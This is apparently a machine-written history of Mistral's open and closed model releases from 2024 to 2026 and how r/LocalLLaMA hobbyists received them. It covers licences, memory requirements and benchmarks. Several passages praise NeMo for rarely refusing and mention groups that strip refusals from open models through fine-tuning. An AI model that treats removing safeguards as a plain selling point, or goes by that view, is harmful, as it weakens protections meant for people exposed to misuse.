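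Within a week, a member posted a thread titled "Mistral Nemo is uncensored" (score 131, 40 comments), reporting that NeMo beat other models of about 13B on the UGI leaderboard, where models score higher for answering questions that others refuse. Unusually, the chat version refused less than the base version, although developers usually add refusals during chat training. Members said it answered even "gnarly" prompts, and one called it a "Gemma 2 27b lite". For these members, the main attraction was the lack of refusals, which safety researchers had criticised in Mistral 7B.

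They had complaints as well. NeMo struggled with complicated instructions and fell into stock phrases familiar from ChatGPT. It was also erratic, giving wild results even at a temperature of 0.3. (Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, and 0.3 is a low setting.)

NeMo suited fine-tuners because training takes much more memory than running a model, and people who could never train a 70B model could train a 12B one. Mistral had also trained NeMo to run with 8-bit weights without losing quality. At 8 bits the weights take 12 GB, which leaves half of a 24 GB card for the text of the conversation. Role-play needs that room because a conversation can run for hours and include many details about the characters. Members reported that NeMo kept track of characters at 8 bits.

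NeMo also saved fine-tuners work because it rarely refused requests, so they didn't have to train out refusals before teaching it anything else. ArliAI, which made a series of role-play fine-tunes called RPMax, described the NeMo version as arguably the most successful "due to how Mistral is already very uncensored in the first place". ArliAI offered that version through its own website, which no commercial service could have done without an agreement with Mistral if NeMo had been released under Codestral's licence.

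Some of these projects were small. nothingiisreal's *MN 12B Celeste V1.9* describes a storytelling model whose makers used a sponsored training run and trained it on Reddit writing prompts, among other data. They trained it on passages of up to 8,000 tokens, although NeMo can handle 128,000. Cognitive Computations, a group known for removing refusals from open models, had released a NeMo version of its Dolphin series by the time of the subreddit's thread.

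### Mistral Large 2

On 24 July, six days after NeMo, Mistral published the weights of its new flagship under a research licence. Even with that restriction, this was a substantial change, as Mistral had kept the first Mistral Large closed five months earlier. In *Mistral Large 2*, Willison called the new model the second open-weights model of GPT-4's class in two days, after Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but "not as open as Llama 3.1". Meta's licence allowed most businesses to use its model and developers to train other models on its output.

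For a hobbyist, the great advantage of Mistral's model over Meta's was that it needed far less memory. At 4 bits, Llama 3.1 405B needs over 200 GB, while Willison found a 4-bit Large 2 available as a 69 GB download, which just fits in the 72 GB of three 24 GB cards. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 2.0* gives a more cautious figure of 75 GB. At about 3 bits, two cards would be enough. Running the model from ordinary memory was slow because Large 2 is a dense model. The desktop that could manage two or three tokens a second with Mixtral 8x22B would produce less than one.

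The subreddit seems to have cared more about being able to download the weights than about the licence. In a thread from 24 or 25 July (score 196, 96 comments), a member argued that the industry was "pivoting towards open models now" and cited Large 2 as evidence, along with Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and a Chinese model that had just switched to Apache. The member recalled that in late 2023 companies had seemed likely to stop releasing weights. AI News' summary of the replies mentions doubts about how much further current designs could improve, but no objection to Mistral's terms. The summary reduced 96 comments to three points, so some members may well have raised objections that it left out.

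Hobbyists elsewhere reacted similarly. In the Hugging Face discussion *123b*, SabinStargem asked a volunteer for a quantized copy as soon as the model appeared, hoping it would be as uncensored as NeMo and would beat Cohere's Command R+, then a favourite among models of around 100B parameters. The only complaint in the exchange was "ugh, gated", meaning that people had to accept conditions on the website before downloading the model.

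One would expect this if most members used models privately, because the research licence would not have affected them. The people it did affect had alternatives. A small business could buy access through Mistral's API, until the company retired that version in March 2025, or run Llama 3.1 70B on its own machines without negotiating with anyone. Mistral's restriction may have led more of these businesses to use Meta's model than to contact Mistral's sales team.

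### The Ministral pair

The two Ministral models of October 2024 were harder to defend to hobbyists. Mistral designed them for phones, laptops and other small devices, but published only the 8B weights, under the research licence. It sold the 3B model through its API and to companies that negotiated a commercial licence.

Mistral could at least say that its earlier closed models were its largest and most expensive, but this time it withheld the smaller of the two. A 3B model needs about 1.5 GB at 4 bits, so it would have run on almost any device, including computers too weak for Mistral 7B. Offering it only over the internet removed most of its purpose, since anyone with a connection can use a better model. Mistral probably reasoned that device makers would pay for a model of this size and that free copies running offline would earn it nothing. But Meta had released a 3B model with open weights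 three weeks earlier, so hobbyists had little reason to wait for Mistral's.

### Mistral Small 3 and Mistral Medium 3

On 30 January 2025, Mistral released Mistral Small 3, a 24B dense model, under Apache 2.0. The previous Mistral Small, released in September 2024, had carried the research licence. In the announcement, Mistral said it was renewing its commitment to Apache 2.0 for general-purpose models and would gradually move away from the research licence, though it reserved the right to sell additional models for specialised needs.

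Small 3 was a good size for the subreddit because at 4 bits it takes 12 GB, half the memory of a 24 GB card. A small business could now use it on the same terms as a hobbyist. Members were still running its successor, Small 3.1, that June. One posted speed tests of ten models on a second-hand AMD card that had cost around $300 (score 30). Small 3.1 produced 31 tokens a second at 4 bits. Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, a mixture of experts that uses about 3 billion parameters per token, produced 68, and the member put that result in the title. The forum had no reason to fault Mistral's licence, but its rivals now offered similar terms and, in this case, a faster model.

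On 7 May, Mistral released Medium 3 without weights. *Medium is the new large* (Willison, 2025) reported a price of $0.40 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens, about the same as OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 Mini, and benchmark scores that Mistral compared to those of much more expensive models. Mistral also sold the model to companies to run on their own systems, which required at least four graphics cards and gave them the privacy that hobbyists got from open weights.

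Medium 3 seemed to conflict with the January commitment because it was a general-purpose model, handling text and images, that Mistral did not publish. Mistral could answer that it had promised only to use Apache 2.0 for the general-purpose models it published, not to publish all of them. That reading fits the wording, but hobbyists who had taken the announcement as a return to its 2023 policy had reason to feel misled.

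Without launch threads, the subreddit's reactions to Medium 3 cannot be compared directly with its reactions to Small 3 or to the closed models of February 2024. The circumstances still give some idea of how much members stood to lose each time. On the combined index in Epoch AI's *Mistral Medium 3*, the model scores 133 and Large 2 scores 126. Mistral Large had the same seven-point lead over Mixtral 8x7B in February 2024. But by May 2025 Meta and Alibaba had each released an open-weights model that scored 132, so members with the hardware could run a model of about the same quality at home.

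Mistral also gave hobbyists more to look forward to than it had in February 2024, when Mensch asked for patience without giving a date. At the end of the Medium 3 announcement, the company wrote that it was working on "something 'large' over the next few weeks" and was excited to "'open' up what's to come". Willison took this as a hint that open weights were coming. Mistral did release a new Mistral Large that hobbyists could download, but not until December.

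## Larger models and stronger rivals, December 2025 to November 2026

On 2 December 2025, Mistral released Mistral Large 3, the first Mistral Large model under the Apache 2.0 licence. The company had kept the original closed and published Large 2 under a research licence. But Large 3 has 675 billion parameters, more than five times as many as Large 2, and few hobbyists had a machine with enough memory for it.

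The table applies the memory rule to Mistral's main releases from then until October 2026.

| Model | Released | Terms | Parameters (billions) | Size at 4 bits | Weights used per token at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | December 2025 | Apache 2.0 | 14 | 7 GB | 7 GB |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Apache 2.0 | 675 | 338 GB | 20.5 GB |
| Devstral Small 2 | December 2025 | Apache 2.0 | 24 | 12 GB | 12 GB |
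| Devstral 2 | December 2025 | Modified MIT | 123 | 61.5 GB | 61.5 GB |
| Mistral Small 4 | March 2026 | Apache 2.0 | 119 | 59.5 GB | 3.3 GB |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | Modified MIT | 128 | 64 GB | 64 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | Mistral's own licence | 1,050 | 525 GB | 26 GB |

A single 24 GB card is enough for Ministral 3 14B or Devstral Small 2. Small 4, Devstral 2 and Medium 3.5 each need three such cards, or a computer with about 96 GB of memory. Small 4 is the most practical of the three at home because it is a mixture of experts. A desktop with a memory bandwidth of 50 GB a second could produce at most about 15 tokens a second with Small 4, but less than one token a second with the other two, which are dense. Large 3 would need 15 cards and Large 4 would need 22, so nearly everyone on the subreddit would have to run them on someone else's servers.

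### Mistral 3

Large 3 was Mistral's first mixture of experts since the Mixtral series, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025). The company released it with Ministral 3, a set of three small dense models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each came in a base version, a chat version and a reasoning version, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. All were under the Apache 2.0 license. The release was a clear improvement for people with modest computers, because Mistral had refused to publish its 3B model in October 2024.

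AI News (2025) summarised three threads about the release. By then the newsletter gave each thread an "activity" figure without defining it, so these figures cannot be compared with the 2024 scores. It also grouped r/LocalLLaMA with r/localLLM, so a December thread could have come from either.

The sizes disappointed many commenters. In a thread announcing the whole family (activity 614), jzn21 pointed out that Mistral had released nothing between 14 and 675 billion parameters, although models of 80 to 400 billion were often the best compromise between quality and hardware. Another commenter wanted a 120B model for a Mac Studio with 96 GB of memory. Several said Mistral should be competing with GPT-OSS 120B, OpenAI's open-weights model. In a separate thread on Mistral's blog post (activity 719), people complained that Large 3 would not fit even in 256 GB.

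The memory rule supports the complaint. Mistral responded with a compressed 4-bit version that ran on a single server with eight Nvidia A100 or H100 cards, a modest requirement for a company but far beyond a hobbyist's means. The complaint applies only to the top of Mistral's range, since the Ministral models were small enough for almost anyone to run.

Commenters in the blog-post thread also objected that Large 3 had a lower Elo rating than Qwen3-235B-2507, an Alibaba model about a third of its size. Elo ratings come from contests between pairs of models, in this case presumably public votes on the site LMArena. Mistral's own announcement is consistent with the objection. It listed Large 3 as sixth among open models on LMArena and second among those that do not reason, so four of the five models ahead of it were reasoning models. Large 3 therefore compared well with other non-reasoning models.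 But someone choosing a model to run has no reason to ignore reasoning models, and Large 3 needed nearly three times the memory of the higher-rated Qwen model.

The same commenters thought Mistral's charts were misleading because they compared Large 3 with DeepSeek V3.1, not the newer V3.2. AI News noted that V3.2 had come out just before Large 3, so Mistral may have prepared its charts too early to include it.

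Opinion on the small models was divided. Some people in the blog-post thread said they were worse than Qwen3 and Google's Gemma models of similar size, and worse than Mistral's own Small 3.2, a 24B model. In the thread on Ministral 3 (activity 356), human-exe thought the new models could replace both Qwen3 and Gemma 3. StyMaar welcomed the base versions, which are useful for fine-tuning. Another commenter asked why Mistral had not published a comparison with its 24B model. Mistral claimed that the chat versions often needed far fewer tokens than comparable models to give an answer, which would save a lot of waiting on a slow home computer.

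### DeepSeek's design and the missing data

Large 3 also closely resembles DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model from December 2024. When someone asked in *Mistral 3 large*, a GitHub discussion among llama.cpp users, whether the program would support the new model, someone replied that it seemed to be "essentially a DeepSeekV3 architecture" with renamed parts and added support for images. The two models are also close in size, at 675 billion and 671 billion parameters respectively.

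The resemblance is a weak reason to criticize Mistral, because DeepSeek had published its architecture, or the plan of its model, for others to use. The expensive part is training the weights, which Mistral said it had done from scratch on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. Miqu, the model that leaked in 2024, relied much more on another company's work because Mistral had started from Meta's weights. The person replying on GitHub thought the similarity would make support easier to add. However, the similarity does weaken any claim that Large 3 was a technical advance over Chinese models.

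On release day, Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, a database that grades how open models are, accused Mistral of "open-washing" because it published Mistral Large 3's weights under Apache 2.0 but not its training data. The index's entry, *Mistral Large 3*, records no information about the data for either pretraining or fine-tuning. Liesenfeld accepted that the model met a need for strong European models and helped organisations keep control of their data. But he argued that without documented training data, nobody could properly evaluate the model's performance or test whether it complied with the law.

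Testers can write new questions or keep their tests private, so he overstated the point about performance. His point about the law is harder to answer, since outsiders cannot tell from the weights alone whether Mistral had the right to use a particular text. The subreddit's purists had made much the same complaint about Mistral's first models.

### Devstral 2

A week later, on 9 December, Mistral released two models for writing code. Mistral AI's *Introducing: Devstral 2 and Mistral Vibe CLI* (2025) reported that the larger, Devstral 2, solved 72.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs. The company called both models "open-source and permissively licensed", but only Devstral Small 2 was released under Apache 2.0.

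Mistral released Devstral 2 under a modified MIT licence. The standard MIT licence allows almost any use, but Mistral's version withholds all rights from companies with worldwide revenue above $20 million a month, which must negotiate their own terms. By the usual definition, a licence that excludes users based on their revenue is not open source, and VentureBeat's *Mistral launches powerful Devstral 2 coding model including open source* (2025) described the models as open "at least in theory". For most members of the subreddit, though, the licence was a great improvement on the 2024 Codestral licence, because a freelance programmer could use Devstral 2 for client work and a small firm could sell a product built on it.

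The reception was warmer than for Large 3. One thread (activity 560), which the 10 December issue of AI News (2025) summarised, celebrated Mistral for releasing three times as many language models in a week as OpenAI had in six years. One commenter, DragonfruitIll660, found Devstral 2 significantly better than Mistral Large 2 even for ordinary chat, although the two models are the same size. Others suspected "new model hype". Someone also praised Mistral's ethics compared with OpenAI's, apparently because Mistral did less to keep people hooked on its products. Long_comment_san still asked for a mixture-of-experts model with 80 to 120 billion parameters.

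Devstral models also drew praise elsewhere. HackerNoon's *Mistral bets on enterprise vibe coding with Devstral 2* quoted a user, from a forum it did not identify, who called one "absolutely my new go-to model" for code. The same user found it "totally worthless" for writing text in other languages, which is surprising for a European model but tolerable in a coding tool. AI News relayed a report from X that Devstral Small 2 had equalled or beaten DeepSeek V3.2, a far larger model, in 71% of an outside group's comparisons. If that result is typical, Mistral's small coding models competed much better with Chinese models than its flagship did.

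By March some of this enthusiasm had faded. In a thread about Mistral's next model, RestaurantHefty322 recalled that Devstral 2 invented function signatures and dropped parameters when it used several tools in a row. These are serious faults in a model meant to work through programming tasks on its own. Another commenter thought it had lagged behind its competitors.

### Small 4 and the memory of NeMo

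On 16 March 2026 Mistral released Small 4, which was almost exactly what people had asked for in December. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026), it is a 119B mixture-of-experts model under Apache 2.0 that combines the functions of Mistral's earlier chat, reasoning, image and coding models. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Mistral Small 4* that the full-precision download was 242 GB.

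Members of r/LocalLLaMA found the model before the official announcement. AGI Agent's *LLM Daily* (2026) recorded more than 370 upvotes and 160 comments on one thread, and more than 341 upvotes on another titled "Mistral 4 Family Spotted". Latent Space's *Claude Cowork Dispatch* (2026), an issue of AI News, later gave activity figures of 1,057 and 687 for the two threads. These figures are high even allowing for the difference in measures.

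Most of the jokes were about the name. One member wrote, "120B class is considered small now, RIP GPU poor." The "GPU poor" are people without expensive graphics cards. Those who had run the Small series on a 24 GB card had a real grievance, because Small 3 took up half of the card and the new version did not fit. People with more memory were pleased, and in the "Family Spotted" thread they welcomed a Mistral model in the same range as GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen's 122B model.

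Small 4 again compared unfavourably with Qwen, but the gap was smaller. One commenter said that it did not beat Qwen3.5-122B overall, and suggested this was because it uses 6.5 billion parameters per token while Qwen's model uses 10 billion. Small 4 would therefore need about a third less computation per token. Someone running the model from ordinary memory might accept a modest loss of quality for the extra speed. Members also wanted to know whether it stayed reliable in conversations longer than 32,000 tokens, where they had seen other small mixture-of-experts models fail.

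Another thread from around March 2026 was plainly negative, but it is known only from AI-Radar's *Disappointment for a new Mistral model*, a short summary of the LocalLLaMA post. The poster complained that few people had adopted a new "Mistral-based" model. Some commenters preferred older Mistral models, especially NeMo, which they remembered as a standard choice for fine-tuning. The summary does not give the thread's score or name the new model, which could be either a hobbyist's fine-tune or one of Mistral's own releases, so the thread should not be taken as the subreddit's overall opinion of Small 4.

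The preference for NeMo still makes sense for people who train models at home. Small 4 has ten times as many parameters, all of which must stay in memory during training, so its mixture-of-experts design helps fine-tuners much less than it helps people who only run the model. Ministral 3 14B was the closest replacement in size, but none of the recorded comments suggest that fine-tuners had adopted it as they had NeMo.

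### Medium 3.5 and a second Microsoft agreement

Mistral had kept Medium 3 closed in 2025, but at the end of April 2026 it published the weights of Medium 3.5, a 128B dense model, under a modified MIT licence. labindex's *Mistral Medium 3.5* lists the model at 77.6% on SWE-bench Verified, about five points above Devstral 2.

Searches found no r/LocalLLaMA threads on Mistral Medium 3.5. In meetpateltech's thread *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026) on Hacker News, a separate forum, one commenter conceded that the model did not beat its rivals but thought it competed well for its size. The commenter estimated that at 4 bits it needed about 70 GB of memory, compared with about 400 GB for the Chinese model GLM 5.1 and almost 600 GB for Kimi K2.5. A Mac with 128 GB of memory cost around $3,500. Its smaller size is the best reply to the criticism that Mistral trailed Chinese models, because the strongest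 of those were too big for a home computer. That reply is less persuasive against Qwen, whose 122B model needed slightly less memory than Medium 3.5 and used far fewer parameters per token.

In July 2026 Mistral made a new agreement with Microsoft worth billions of dollars. Their far smaller 2024 deal had drawn heavy criticism, but it is unclear whether the subreddit objected this time.

Changes at Mistral since 2024 answered part of the old criticism. Mistral had released a closed flagship model on the day it announced the 2024 partnership, but three months after the 2026 agreement it published the weights of its largest model. It had trained that model in its own European data centres, so it no longer needed Azure for all its computing power. The worry about dependence is harder to dismiss, because a company has more to lose when a partner accounts for billions of dollars.

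### Large 4

Mistral offered a preview of Large 4 through its API on 6 October 2026 and promised the weights by the end of the month. Three days later, Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) noted that the announcement used the term "open-weight" six times while Mistral's documentation still listed the weights and the licence as coming soon. Mistral released the weights on 29 October under a new licence, replacing Apache 2.0, which had covered its top model for the previous eleven months.

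*Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the licence as an adapted MIT licence that lets people use, modify, train and redistribute the model, including commercially. However, any company that runs a "Model as a Service" business needs Mistral's permission for every commercial use of Large 4, however small its revenue. Such a business gives customers access to a model through an API or hosted service and lets them control the inputs, settings or training data to a significant degree. A firm can use the model internally or build it into a particular feature of its software without asking.

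The boundary is unclear for products that let customers type whatever they like. A fine-tuner such as ArliAI would probably need a separate agreement to offer a version of Large 4 on its website.

The exception also affects hobbyists, because they cannot run Large 4 at home and have to rely on a host. Even the compressed version needs four of Nvidia's data-centre chips, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). Any company may host Large 3, so customers can choose a host whose price and privacy policy they like, but Mistral decides which companies may offer Large 4 in competition with its own service.

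Mistral called Large 4 the best open-weights model for coding. The table compares it with two leading Chinese models at the time of release. The first row is a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the other rows cover programming and computer security.

| Test | Mistral Large 4 | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, version 5 | 26 | 32 | 32 |
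| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (programming) | 41% | 40% | 31% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | 19.7% | 17.8% | 19.3% |
| Cyber Index (finding and fixing security flaws) | 51% | 36% | 57% |

The coding claim was true on these tests, but only by a small margin. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* gives two stronger arguments for the model. Large 4 matched GLM-5.3 on a broader coding index while using 47% fewer tokens, and in blind comparisons, graders preferred its code to GLM-5.3's 64% of the time. They preferred Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model from Anthropic, over Large 4 in 78% of comparisons.

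On general ability, Large 4 was clearly behind. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, reported that it came tenth of 23 models on the Intelligence Index, and that Mistral's own documentation described it as the best open-weights model from the West but behind the leading Chinese ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, more than twice as much. (Medium 3.5's score of 39 in labindex looks better than Large 4's 26, but it almost certainly comes from an earlier version of the index.)

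The lead in coding did not last. Cornelißen noted that the Chinese company Moonshot was about to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 67% on Terminal-Bench. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best model with downloadable weights, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

Mistral was more open about safety than in 2023, when it released its first model without mentioning the subject. It reported that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious requests about computer attacks, the highest rate it had measured among open models. It also admitted the model might make attacks easier and promised better safeguards. Maier pointed out that the figure does not measure how easily fine-tuning removes these refusals.

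Two searches found no r/LocalLLaMA threads on Large 4. The closest evidence of affection is a joke that spread on X and Reddit in June 2026 about "Le Chaton Fat", an imaginary Mistral model with more than 30 trillion parameters and a speed of "1,000 meows per second". Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported that Mistral nicknamed Large 4 "Le Chonk", slang for a very fat cat, as a nod to people who had hoped for a huge model from the company. Franzen did not say which parts of Reddit had shared the joke. The joke suggests that many people online wanted a European company to catch up with its American and Chinese rivals, but the hobbyists of r/LocalLLaMA had asked Mistral for smaller models the previous winter.
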